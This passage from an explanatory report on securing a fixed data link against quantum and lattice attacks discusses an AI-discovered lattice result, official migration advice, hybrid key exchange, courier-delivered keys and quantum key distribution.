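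Cryptographers still take the algorithm seriously because somebody may improve it. ML-KEM gets its higher security levels from a larger rank, not a larger degree, and the rank appears in the exponent of the new attack's running time. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the role of the rank. If the factor poly(k) disappeared and every hidden constant were 1, the formula would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, operations. This calculation shows how much of ML-KEM's resistance to this attack comes from one factor that people have only begun to study, but it is not a forecast, because the constants may be huge. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but does not know whether they will reduce the number of operations the attack needs at real key sizes.

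Anthropic's other three papers are better news for unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk, the set also shows how solving one lattice problem helps with another, and gives more precise estimates of the performance of known techniques. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. Because a failed search is stronger evidence when the search was thorough, CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put in.

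The main claims are less likely to turn out wrong than Simon's, because Anthropic also published them in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (Root.cz, *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*). CIRG's assessment is the best guide so far to what the result means for a real system, which a correct proof does not settle. CIRG recommended developing alternatives to ML-KEM, even though one of its members, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped to design it.

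CIRG also mentions in a footnote that other researchers have used an OpenAI result to attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. It gives no estimate of the computation needed for real key sizes. If such attacks ever became practical, an attacker would not have to wait for a quantum computer.

### Published results, official statements and rumours

Days before the release, Aaronson wrote that AI labs would soon publish a major theoretical result in codebreaking, and they did. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that he had also heard rumours of further-reaching breaks that would be dangerous if real. Nobody has published such a break.

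The official statements of 2 December fall between the two, because the NSA did not name the systems that the AI companies' discoveries affect. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that the agency called the advances in AI, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director denied an immediate and widespread threat but warned that rapidly improving AI could create risks later. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice.

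That advice was to move faster to CNSA 2.0, and therefore to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The investor Nic Carter, quoted in The Block, suggested that a laboratory may have found a faster way to break RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, or that the NSA may have been worried about the lattice result in a general way. The second fits the advice poorly, since an agency that no longer trusted lattices would hardly tell the owners of classified networks to adopt lattice-based algorithms sooner. But the first remains a guess, and the agency may simply want to keep the news about lattices from delaying a move it had already ordered.

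### Migrate faster, or add a second foundation?

CIRG, Ryan and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre all advise organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. A company that waits for certainty about lattices before replacing its elliptic curves keeps the system that needs far fewer qubits to break. Ryan adds that a company already using ML-KEM should do nothing for now, because a hasty change is more likely to expose its data than the new attack is. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is the best possible time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway.

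Bernstein objects to the confidence in ML-KEM, and did so five months before Anthropic's papers. In the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), he answered somebody who had defended using ML-KEM alone on the grounds that no known attack gained anything from its structure and that a theorem supported its hardness. He made three objections besides the software flaws, such as KyberSlash, that he also counts as part of the risk:

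- **Structure has failed before.** Some earlier schemes used lattices of rank 1, and a quantum computer could break one famous example in polynomial time. ML-KEM's designers chose higher ranks partly because of such attacks, and Bernstein doubted that the boundary would hold.
- **General attacks keep improving.** A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice scheme of dimension 256 would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Later attacks reduced this so much that cautious designs now use far larger dimensions. A paper of February 2026 claims to save a few more bits by using ML-KEM's structure.
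- **The theorem covers other sizes.** It says that solving random examples of the problem is as hard as solving the worst cases of a related one. Even for unstructured lattices, the best complete proof needs a dimension well above 10,000, and ML-KEM's largest is 1,024.

The defenders' replies are mostly practical. In 2023, Bernstein accused NIST of overstating the strength of ML-KEM's smallest version. NIST's Dustin Moody replied that the question could not be answered with scientific certainty and that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis. Ryan, writing after Anthropic's release, still considers the foundations solid. Losing a few bits of security matters little to ML-KEM-1024. A five-bit loss makes an attack 32 times faster, but the best known attack takes well over 2²⁰⁰ operations.

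Anthropic's result strengthens Bernstein's first objection because its algorithm works at any fixed rank, though only in theory. His usual remedy is to use an elliptic curve alongside ML-KEM. That would help only against an attack that runs on ordinary computers, such as a practical version of the one in CIRG's footnote, so the result does not strengthen the case for it.

CIRG's advice combines both positions. CIRG recommends the highest security level that an application can support, hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems whose algorithms the owner can replace quickly. The owner of a fixed link can easily follow all of this advice.

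### A second algorithm on a fixed link

Three key-establishment methods are the main candidates to back up ML-KEM. The sizes below are for their high-security versions, and the last column gives the time to send one public key and one ciphertext at 400 gigabits per second.

| Method | Mathematics | Public key | Ciphertext | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | Structured lattice | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 0.06 microseconds |
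| HQC-5 | Error-correcting code, structured | About 7,200 bytes | About 14,400 bytes | 0.4 microseconds |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | Unstructured lattice | 21,520 bytes | 21,696 bytes | 0.9 microseconds |
| Classic McEliece 6688128 | Error-correcting code | 1,044,992 bytes | 208 bytes | 21 microseconds |

FrodoKEM uses noisy equations like ML-KEM's but fills its 1,344-by-1,344 table with unrelated random numbers, so its keys are longer. Bernstein showed that in the original version of its smallest size, an attacker could feasibly decrypt one of 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts sent to the same public key. The designers revised the scheme. On a link that makes a new key pair for every exchange, each public key receives only one ciphertext anyway.

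Classic McEliece is based on a 1978 proposal by Robert McEliece. Each encryptor has a secret, fast way to correct errors in its own code and publishes only a disguised description of that code. The encryptor at the other end picks 128 of 6,688 positions at random and uses the description to compute 1,664 check bits, which make up the 208-byte ciphertext. The first encryptor recovers the 128 positions from these bits and uses the positions to derive the shared secret. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover them without the secret method, even with a quantum computer. The published description is the public key, a table of 1,664 by 5,024 bits, or about 1 MB.

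A web server would have to send that megabyte to every new visitor. On a fixed link, a technician can install each encryptor's public key in the other device, and every later exchange then takes only 208 bytes. Installing the keys in advance also avoids IKEv2's limit of 64 kilobytes per payload. But the key pair stays in use, so someone who later steals the private key can recover the McEliece secrets from old recordings, though the fresh ML-KEM keys would still protect the traffic. The technician can limit the damage by replacing the key pair at regular visits.

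HQC is the easiest to combine with ML-KEM, because its messages fit into the existing IPsec handshake. With k₀ as the key from the elliptic-curve exchange and N₁ and N₂ as the two random numbers, the encryptors proceed as follows:

1. They run ML-KEM-1024, obtain the secret s₁ and compute seed₁ = PRF(k₀, s₁ ‖ N₁ ‖ N₂). From seed₁ they derive a new key k₁.
2. They run HQC-5, obtain the secret s₂ and compute seed₂ = PRF(k₁, s₂ ‖ N₁ ‖ N₂).
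3. They derive the session keys from seed₂.

If an attacker records this exchange and in 2040 has both a large quantum computer and a practical attack on module lattices, the attacker can compute k₀, s₁ and k₁, but not s₂, which is needed to compute seed₂. If HQC fails instead and ML-KEM holds, the attacker lacks s₁ and so cannot compute k₁. The three exchanges total about 25 kilobytes, on a link that can carry 180 terabytes an hour in each direction. The two additional round trips add about 2 milliseconds over 100 kilometres.

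The same AI models can study both algorithms, so both can fail together, as encryptors from two suppliers can. Suppose that each algorithm has a 10 per cent chance of failing while the data is still sensitive, and that a break of ML-KEM raises the chance of a break of HQC to 30 per cent. The chance that both fail is then 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for ML-KEM alone. The drawback, as with any hybrid, is that the encryptor needs more software.

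Each of the three backups to ML-KEM has a drawback. FrodoKEM protects against an attack that exploits structure, but a correct version of Simon's algorithm could break both FrodoKEM and ML-KEM. HQC does not use lattices, and NIST chose it as the backup to ML-KEM in 2025. However, its standard is not due until 2027, and its codes also have algebraic structure. Classic McEliece has the longest record of resisting attack, but few encryptors support it. A company that buys equipment now should therefore choose ML-KEM-1024 and require the supplier to add HQC in a software update once the standard is final.

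The benefit of the second algorithm depends on how long the traffic must stay secret. It adds little protection for weights that lose their value within a year, because an attacker would need both a much better lattice attack and a quantum computer to run it within that year. It adds far more for classified training data that must stay secret for 25 years, because an attacker has all that time to improve on what Anthropic published.

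## Can keys be delivered without public-key cryptography?

ML-KEM and its possible backups depend on mathematical problems that somebody may one day solve, but a random key that a courier carries to both ends of a link does not. Governments used keys delivered this way long before public-key cryptography appeared in the 1970s, and the owner of a fixed link still can. The difficulty is keeping the key secret from when it is generated until both encryptors have erased it.

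### From the hardware module to the encryptors

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that generates and stores keys. If it stands at one of the two sites, only the far end needs a delivery, and a careful owner might proceed as follows:

1. Two employees, neither of whom can operate the module alone, have it generate a random 256-bit key K and load K into the local encryptor.
2. The module generates another 256 random bits, called share A, and computes share B = K ⊕ A.
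3. The employees store A and B on separate carriers, such as smart cards, and seal each carrier in a numbered bag that shows tampering.
4. A courier takes A to the far end. When staff there have checked the seal, a different courier brings B.
5. Two custodians each load one share. The encryptor computes A ⊕ B, which equals K, so nobody ever sees the whole key.
6. Both encryptors compute a short check value from K, and staff compare the two values to confirm that the keys match.
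7. Staff destroy the carriers in front of a witness and record it.

If the module stands in a central key office instead, couriers have to make the same two deliveries to each end.

A thief who steals one share learns nothing about the key. In an 8-bit example, if K is 10110010 and A is 01101101, then B is 11011111. A thief who has only B cannot rule out any of the 256 possible keys, because each one fits B with exactly one value of A, and all values of A are equally likely. Cutting the key into two 128-bit halves would be much worse, because a thief with one half would have only 2¹²⁸ keys left to try, which Grover's algorithm reduces to about 2⁶⁴ steps.

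The couriers travel one after the other so that a theft on the first trip does no harm. If the first bag arrives open, staff cancel the key before B leaves the building. A skilled thief may be able to open and reseal a bag, but would have to do this to both bags to get the key.

The key also has to be truly random. *RFC 8784*, the 2020 standard for using such keys in IPsec, recommends at least 256 bits of randomness and warns against deriving the key from a password, because an attacker who poses as one end can test likely passwords on an ordinary computer. Generating the key in a hardware module avoids this mistake, but the module's random-number generator could have a backdoor, as Juniper's did. To guard against this, the owner can XOR two values generated on modules from different suppliers. The result is unpredictable if either module works properly.

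### Mixing the carried key into the session key

IPsec encryptors agree on keys using a protocol called IKEv2. Its long-standing "pre-shared key" setting does not help here, because the encryptors use that key only to prove their identities, not to derive session keys. An attacker who has recorded the exchange and can break it can read the traffic without the pre-shared key.

Fluhrer and colleagues therefore added a separate key, here called P, that does affect the session keys. The encryptors first run their usual exchange, which gives both of them a key k. They then compute

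k′ = PRF(P, k),

leaving out a constant, and derive the session keys from k′. As before, PRF is a keyed hash function.

If the usual exchange includes ML-KEM, the session keys stay safe as long as ML-KEM is unbroken or the carried key P is secret. An attacker who has broken both the elliptic curve and ML-KEM knows k but still has to guess P, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps even with Grover's algorithm. If the attacker has stolen P but cannot break ML-KEM, k stays secret provided that the hash function hides its input as well as its key, which cryptographers expect of the functions in common use.

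The encryptors also mix P into the keys they use to authenticate each other. If the two ends hold different values of P, the connection fails before any traffic flows. This also stops an impersonator who can forge signatures but doesn't know P, so the carried key is a backup for ML-DSA too.

This protection is assured only if at least one of the two encryptors requires P. The standard lets administrators make P optional at both ends while they upgrade a large network. But then an attacker who can break public-key cryptography in real time can delete the message that offers P and forge the signatures, which is the same kind of downgrade as with ML-KEM. A wrong setting could also leave P out. With only two encryptors, the owner can make P mandatory from the first day.

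The 2020 method also leaves the handshake less well protected, because the encryptors exchange their identities and settings before P takes effect. An attacker with a recording and a quantum computer could read these, though not the traffic. *RFC 9867* (Smyslov, 2025) closes this gap by mixing P in earlier, after ML-KEM but before the two ends identify themselves. This normally takes one more round trip, but encryptors that already use an extra exchange for ML-KEM can send the messages about P along with it.

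In MACsec, staff can install the carried key as the CAK, the long-term key under which the devices send each other session keys. The devices don't mix it with another key, so the traffic is only as safe as the carried key. An owner with two encryptors in series can still get both kinds of protection by running MACsec with a carried key on one and IPsec with ML-KEM on the other. The NSA's guidance on symmetric keys for CSfC, its programme for protecting classified data with commercial products, accepts carried keys in both IPsec and MACsec as a defence against quantum computers.

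### How many keys must the couriers deliver?

If n sites all connect directly to one another, each has n − 1 partners. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the sites need n(n − 1)/2 keys.

| Sites or devices | One key per pair | One key each with a central server |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 1 million | About 500 billion | 1 million |

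Delivering keys by courier is manageable for ten sites. They need 45 keys in total, but each site can receive its nine keys in one pair of deliveries because nine keys total only 288 bytes. An eleventh site would add ten keys and require every existing site to load a new one. The method is impractical for the internet, because a million devices would need half a trillion keys and a courier would have to visit both ends before two strangers could connect for the first time.

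Fluhrer and colleagues recommend against giving all the sites the same key, although it would save work. Any site could record the traffic between two others and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. More people would also have access to the key, and a single theft would endanger every link.

A central key server reduces the number of keys and avoids this weakness. Each site shares one carried key with the server. When sites X and Y want to communicate, the server generates a new key and sends each site a copy encrypted with that site's carried key. This uses only symmetric cryptography, so Shor's algorithm does not help an attacker.

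But the server has access to every key it hands out, so an intruder there can read the traffic on all the links. If the server fails, the sites cannot get new keys. Someone who steals site X's long-term key can also decrypt the keys in old recordings and use them to read X's earlier traffic. The owner can reduce the risk by running two servers with separate staff and having each encryptor XOR the keys it gets from both. An intruder then has to break into both servers. The sites can also run ML-KEM with each other and mix in the server's key as P, so that the server's key alone is not enough to decrypt the traffic.

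With two sites, a server would require carrying two keys instead of one and give attackers another machine to target. With ten sites, it would save only 35 keys, which hardly justifies a single point of failure. A server makes more sense for an organisation with hundreds of sites.

### What a stolen key exposes

A carried key that stays the same for a year gives no forward secrecy against an attacker who can break the public-key exchange. If the attacker steals the key on the last day, they can decrypt all the traffic they recorded during the year.

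The encryptors can limit the damage by advancing the key. Each night, both compute

Pᵢ₊₁ = H(Pᵢ)

and erase Pᵢ. H is a one-way function, such as a cryptographic hash, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose that couriers bring a new key every 90 days and that a thief copies P₆₀ on day 60. The thief can compute P₆₁ to P₉₀, but not P₁ to P₅₉, so the traffic of the first 59 days stays secret.

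Forward secrecy depends on actually erasing old keys. Flash memory often keeps old copies of data that a program has overwritten, so the key should stay inside hardware designed to erase it. A backup of the original key in a safe would defeat the scheme, because anyone who opened the safe could compute all 90 keys.

Neither of the two IPsec standards defines this nightly step, so the owner has to ask the supplier for it. Smyslov's method is the better basis because it lets the encryptors mix a fresh key into a running connection. Under the older standard, they use P only when they set up a new connection, so they would have to drop the existing one to bring in the next day's key. Smyslov's method also lets one end offer several keys, with a short check value for each, and the other end choose one that it holds. If a power failure has left a device a day behind, it can offer the next few keys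 until one matches.

Advancing the key does not lock out a thief who already has it. The thief can apply H every night just as the encryptors do. Security returns only when the encryptors add randomness that the thief doesn't know, which may come from the next courier or from QKD. It can also come from ML-KEM, if the nightly step includes a fresh ML-KEM secret sᵢ:

Pᵢ₊₁ = H(Pᵢ ‖ sᵢ).

A thief who cannot break ML-KEM then loses access after one night. Even a thief who can break it has to record every nightly exchange, because missing a single sᵢ prevents them from computing any later key.

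Without such a step, the time between deliveries determines how long an undetected theft stays useful. Delivering years of keys at once is technically easy, since a new 32-byte key for every hour of ten years comes to 2.8 megabytes, which fits on almost any smart memory device. If the encryptor erases each key after use, old traffic stays safe, but someone who copies the whole stock on the first day can use it for the full ten years. More frequent deliveries shorten this period but require more trips and more people to handle keys.

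The people who handle carried keys are their oldest weakness. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key material for the Navy's cipher machines to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, until his arrest in 1985. He had authorised access to the keys and copied them, so there was no broken seal to reveal the theft. If each key were split between two custodians, a spy like Walker would have to recruit the other one. Mixing the carried key with one established by ML-KEM protects the traffic even if both custodians are dishonest, as long as ML-KEM remains unbroken.

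### Cloudflare's objection, and the case for closed government links

Cloudflare (2026) rejected the 2020 standard for its own IPsec service mainly because the standard lacks forward secrecy. Cloudflare considers an attacker who records traffic now, obtains a copy of a long-lived carried key, and breaks the Diffie–Hellman exchange when a quantum computer becomes available. It instead chose ML-KEM together with an elliptic curve, with fresh secrets for every exchange.

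The objection is right when a carried key alone protects an ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchange. Fluhrer and colleagues designed the method for that purpose because they did not expect IKEv2 to get post-quantum key exchange soon. Encryptors can now run ML-KEM as well, so the attacker Cloudflare describes would also need a practical attack on ML-KEM.

Cloudflare also has a different kind of network to protect, one that connects many customers' offices to data centres around the world. Couriers could not keep all those devices supplied with keys. A closed government link has two known ends, and the agency may already employ cleared couriers and key custodians for its other equipment. If the link carries classified training data that has to stay secret for 25 years, the agency also has more reason to worry about progress in attacks on lattice-based cryptography. For such a link, a backup with no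 mathematical structure to attack is worth a few courier trips a year.

US defence policy, however, is moving away from pre-shared keys. In November 2025, Katherine Arrington issued the memo *Preparing for Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* while performing the duties of chief information officer at the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *Migrating From Traditional Algorithms To Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the department must replace pre-shared keys with NIST-approved public-key algorithms by 31 December 2030. The rule covers national security systems and the department's other systems, though some of the memo's deadlines have exceptions.

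Wiley Rein also lists a deadline for phasing out "symmetric keys", which would rule out AES if taken literally. ExecutiveGov describes a narrower rule against symmetric-key protocols used to protect against quantum computers. ExecutiveGov's reading is more plausible because CNSA 2.0 requires AES-256.

It is less clear whether the department would let a link keep a carried key in addition to ML-KEM. A department with thousands of systems has good reason to end manual key handling, but that reason hardly applies to one link between two guarded buildings. An AI company that builds a link to a defence site should use ML-KEM as the main method and be able to switch off the carried key without replacing the encryptors. The company can decide for itself how to deliver keys on its own private links.

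### A disk full of random bits

A carried key still relies on AES to encrypt the traffic. The one-time pad removes that dependence by using one random bit for each bit of data. The sender computes C = M ⊕ R, where M is the data and R is a stretch of the pad, and the receiver computes C ⊕ R to recover M. Without R, every possible file of that length fits the ciphertext equally well, so no amount of computing power can identify the right one.

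Couriers could deliver the pad on a 20-terabyte disk, with an identical disk kept at the sending site. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 terabytes, so the pad would cover nine transfers. It would cover only one transfer of a 12.6-terabyte checkpoint. A 400-gigabit link running at full speed in one direction would use up the whole pad in under seven minutes.

The sites must never use any part of the pad twice, for the same reason that a GCM nonce must never repeat. They also need an authentication tag, because an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the weights.

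The equipment would also be slow. A hardware generator that produces 1 gigabit per second needs about 44 hours to fill the disk. Generating the bits from a short key with AES would be faster, but no safer than encrypting the traffic with ordinary AES. A hard disk that reads 250 megabytes per second needs 2.3 hours to supply the pad for a transfer that the link could otherwise finish in 42 seconds.

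In return, the company gets protection against a break of AES-256, for which nobody has a practical method. It must also guard two disks, since anyone who copies one and records the link can read all nine models. One advantage of the pad over carrying a model is that couriers can deliver it before the model exists. If the company can wait for a courier, however, it could avoid sending the weights over the fibre by putting the nine models on the same 20-terabyte disk, encrypted with AES-256, and sending the 32-byte key with a second courier.

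## How does quantum key distribution work, and where does it break?

In quantum key distribution (QKD), two devices create a key over the fibre itself. This allows a new key every few minutes, which couriers cannot deliver, and removes the risk that a dishonest courier or custodian copies the key. The devices use the errors that eavesdropping causes to calculate how much an eavesdropper could know about the key. The key's secrecy then depends on the laws of physics and on equipment that behaves as the theory assumes, and the best-known attacks exploit the equipment.

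### BB84, step by step

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the first QKD protocol, BB84, in 1984. The sender encodes each bit in the polarisation of a photon, the direction in which its light wave vibrates, using one of two bases. In the upright basis (+), 0° means 0 and 90° means 1. In the diagonal basis (×), 45° means 0 and 135° means 1. A receiver that measures in the sender's basis reads the bit correctly, but one that measures in the other basis gets 0 or 1 at random and destroys the original polarisation, so it cannot try again. Nobody can copy the photon before measuring it, because quantum mechanics rules out copying unknown quantum states.

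1. Preparation: for each photon, the sender picks a random bit and a random basis.
2. Measurement: the receiver picks its own random basis for each photon and notes the result.
3. Sifting: over an ordinary connection, the two ends announce their bases, but not their bits. They keep only the bits for which the bases match.
4. Error estimation: they reveal a random sample of these bits, count the errors and discard the sample.
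5. Error correction: they compare the parity of blocks of bits, meaning whether a block contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the parities differ, they halve the block and compare again until they find the wrong bit.
6. Privacy amplification: both ends shorten the key with the same randomly chosen hash function, which removes whatever an attacker may have learned.

The first three steps might go like this for eight photons:

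| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender's basis | + | × | + | × | × | + | + | × |
| Polarisation | 90° | 45° | 0° | 135° | 135° | 0° | 90° | 45° |
| Receiver's basis | + | + | + | × | + | × | + | × |
| Receiver's result | 1 | 1 (random) | 0 | 1 | 0 (random) | 0 (random) | 1 | 0 |
| Sifted key | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 0 |

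Suppose an attacker measures every photon and sends a replacement. The attacker doesn't know the bases, so they pick the wrong one half the time. The replacement then has the wrong polarisation, and the receiver gets the wrong bit in half of those cases, so a quarter of the sifted bits are wrong. If the two ends compare 100 of those bits, the chance that they see no error is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

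An attacker who measures only a few photons causes fewer errors and learns less, which is why the last step is necessary. For example, if an attacker knows one of two bits, x or y, the two ends can replace the pair with x ⊕ y, even if they don't know which bit the attacker has. The attacker then knows nothing about the result.

### How much key is left

Real equipment always causes some errors, and the two ends cannot tell these from an attacker's. They therefore have to blame every error on an attacker. For an error rate e, the share of the sifted bits that they can keep is

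r = 1 − 2h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The function h is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty about a bit that is wrong with probability e. The formula subtracts h(e) twice because error correction reveals at least h(e) bits for each sifted bit, and an attacker who caused the errors can know up to another h(e) bits.

At an error rate of 2 per cent, h is 0.141 and r is 0.717, so a million sifted bits give about 717,000 secret ones. At 5 per cent, r falls to 0.43. At 11 per cent, h is almost exactly one half and no secret bits are left. The devices must then discard all the sifted bits, even if a dirty connector caused the errors.

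The formula assumes an endless supply of bits. In a short run, the sample may have a lower error rate than the rest of the key, so the two ends have to shorten the key further. Borges, Salari and colleagues (2026), in *A deployed four-city entanglement-based QKD network with real-time key delivery*, describe part of Slovakia's national network, in which a source sends each end one photon from an entangled pair. They found that their privacy amplification can leave a longer key than the proofs for finite runs allow. Such a key may still be secret, but the proofs don't guarantee it. Their system also discards data that contains errors, and correcting the errors instead would raise the provable key rate by a factor of 4.1 to 6.6.

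### Decoy pulses

BB84 is designed for single photons, but most systems use a weak laser, whose pulses contain a random number of photons. In *Quantum-Secured DSP-Lite Data Transmission Architectures for AI-Driven Data Centres*, Ji, He and colleagues (2025) used pulses averaging 0.523 photons. By the usual statistics of laser light, 59 per cent of such pulses are empty, 31 per cent contain one photon and nearly 10 per cent contain two or more.

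Pulses with several photons are a weakness because an attacker with very advanced equipment could keep one photon from each, wait until the two ends announce their bases, and then measure it without causing any error. The attacker would block most other pulses and hide this in the normal loss of the fibre. Over 100 kilometres, the receiver expects light from only about 0.5 per cent of the pulses, so the attacker has far more multi-photon pulses than they need.

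The sender can expose this attack by randomly mixing in weaker pulses, called decoys, and announcing afterwards which pulses were decoys. Ji and colleagues' decoys contained 0.131 photons on average, a quarter as many as the signal pulses. Without an attack, the receiver should therefore detect a signal pulse about four times as often as a decoy. Pulses with several photons are about 12 times as common among the signals as among the decoys, so if an attacker lets only these pulses through, the ratio rises from about four to about 12. The attacker cannot correct this, because a two-photon pulse looks the same whether it came from a signal or a decoy.

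A true single-photon source would make decoys unnecessary. Photonics Online's *Researchers Achieve Record Distance For Quantum Key Distribution With Single Photons* reports that even imperfect sources can perform nearly as well as ideal ones.

### QKD needs a key to start with

The two ends do everything after the measurement over an ordinary connection. An attacker may listen to this connection but must not be able to change its messages. Otherwise, the attacker could impersonate each end to the other, as in an unauthenticated Diffie–Hellman exchange.

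The ends can authenticate their messages with a short secret key that they already share, which a courier has to bring before QKD starts. One method uses a tag of the same form as GCM's, but adds 128 fresh key bits where GCM adds the output of AES. An attacker with unlimited computing power then has at most about a 1 in 2¹¹² chance of forging the tag of a one-megabyte message. Each message uses up 128 bits of key, which the devices replace from the key that QKD produces.

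The ends can instead sign their messages with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA after a technician has pinned the public keys. QKD's security then depends on a mathematical assumption again, but only while the exchange is running. An attacker who breaks the signature scheme ten years later cannot measure photons that no longer exist, so the old keys remain secret. With ML-KEM, by contrast, anyone who records the exchange and later breaks the algorithm can recover the key.

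### What distance does to the key rate

Good fibre loses about 0.2 decibels of light per kilometre. The share that arrives after L kilometres is

η = 10^(−0.02L),

which is 1 per cent at 100 kilometres and one part in 10 billion at 500. Ordinary fibre links amplify the light every 80 kilometres or so, according to *Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution over 511 km Optical Fiber* (2021). An amplifier makes copies, so it would destroy the quantum signal.

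Without a relay, no QKD protocol can produce more than −log₂(1 − η) secret bits per pulse, where η is the fraction of light that gets through the link. This repeaterless limit is about 1.44η when the loss is high. Twin-field QKD can exceed it by using a station in the middle. Each end sends a weak pulse to the station, where the two pulses meet at a half-silvered mirror with a detector on each side. One detector clicks if the waves are in step and the other if they are out of step. The station announces which one clicked. This reveals whether the two ends' bits match but not what they are, and each end can work out the other's bit from its own.

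A click needs only one photon, which may come from either end and has to travel only half the distance. The key rate therefore falls with √η instead of η. For perfect equipment that sends a billion pulses per second, the limits are:

| Distance | Light that arrives, η | Limit without a relay | Limit with one relay in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 in 100 | 14.5 million bits/s | 152 million bits/s |
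| 300 km | 1 in 1 million | 1,440 bits/s | 1.4 million bits/s |
| 500 km | 1 in 10 billion | 0.14 bits/s | 14,400 bits/s |

Real systems reach much less, partly because detectors sometimes click in complete darkness. These dark clicks are random, so half of them give the wrong bit. Once dark clicks make up 22 per cent of all clicks, the error rate reaches 11 per cent and there is no key left. The best detectors have few dark clicks but must be kept below −270 °C.

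Twin-field QKD also needs the two light waves to stay in step over hundreds of kilometres. *Coherent Quantum Communications Across National Scale Telecommunication Infrastructure* (Pittaluga, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on commercial fibre in Germany, where the waves drifted apart by about 8,000 radians, or more than 1,000 full cycles, per second. The equipment reduced this to about half a radian per second, using detectors that need cooling only to −30 °C. *Digital Coherent Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution with Gaussian-Modulated Coherent States* (Ishihara, Tanji and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the drift and correcting for it in software, which would make the stabilising hardware unnecessary. The team has only simulated the basic protocol so far.

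### Results on real links

The fastest recent result on a working link was over a short distance. Lightwave's *Quantum Corridor and Toshiba showcase cross-state quantum-secured distribution* describes 21.8 kilometres of live fibre on which QKD supplied keys for AES-256-GCM for 48 hours with no packet loss. *Self-stabilized high-dimensional quantum key distribution on a metropolitan free-space link* (2026) describes a test by researchers in Jena of a connection that runs mostly through the air above a city, but its rates are estimates. Pittaluga and colleagues' experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, and the Slovak network cover longer routes.

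| Link | Distance | Key rate | Time to make one 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Corridor and Toshiba | 21.8 km of fibre | 1.5 million bits/s | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Jena | 1.7 km of air, 0.7 km of fibre | 59,000 to 95,000 bits/s | 3 to 4 milliseconds |
| Slovakia | 109 km of fibre | 13.5 bits/s | 19 seconds |
| Frankfurt to Kehl, twin-field | 254 km of fibre | 110 bits/s | 2.3 seconds |

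The twin-field link is more than twice as long as the Slovak one and eight times as fast, but the two systems differ in many other ways. On a Slovak link of 142.9 kilometres, the existing method gave no provable key. Fibre quality matters as well as length, so Foletto, Abu Yahia and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying QKD on the fiber links of the National Quantum Communication Infrastructure*, measured Swedish links before choosing equipment for them, then ran one of the links successfully for a month.

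Twin-field records keep improving, as in *1-Mbps Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution over 200 km* (2026). Bluewin's *Una rete quantistica senza relais* (2026) reports that a Peking University team connected 20 chip-based devices in pairs over 370 kilometres of fibre and that every pair beat the repeaterless limit. The announced "3,700 kilometres" is the sum of all the pairs' distances, so no key travelled that far. 沈 (2026), in *量子科技经纬丨量子通信从“点对点”走向“网络化”* in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, mentions a chip-based network that delivered keys over 540 kilometres.

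Satellites can distribute keys over much longer distances, because little light is lost in empty space and the beam passes through only a few kilometres of dense air. In 2025, Yang Li and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the small Chinese satellite Jinan-1 had produced up to 1.07 million secret bits in one pass over a ground station, enough for about 4,200 AES keys. They also connected Beijing with a station in South Africa, 12,900 kilometres away. The satellite made one key with each station and combined the two, so it held both. Passes last only minutes, and clouds block the light. For two sites already linked by fibre, a satellite is useful mainly when the fibre is too long for quantum key distribution.

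### Trusted nodes and key servers

Most long QKD routes are chains of shorter ones. Suppose site A shares the key 1011 with a station in the middle, and the station shares the key 0110 with site B. The station publishes the XOR of the two keys, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. Site B XORs this with its own key and gets 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011, which is site A's key. An eavesdropper on either fibre learns nothing about the key, but the station knows it, so engineers call the station a trusted node.

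*Deployed trusted-node quantum key distribution over 300 km* (2026) describes a 303-kilometre link between Linköping and Stockholm with one trusted node, though 33 of those kilometres were fibre on spools. Lightwave's *Orange and Adtran demonstrate 400G transmission of quantum key distribution (QKD) technology* describes a 184-kilometre laboratory route that needed two trusted nodes. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai, more than 2,000 kilometres long, has 32. If an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of getting into each of 32 nodes, the yearly chance of getting into at least one is 28 per cent. Every node therefore needs the same guards, locks and vetted staff as the sites at the ends.

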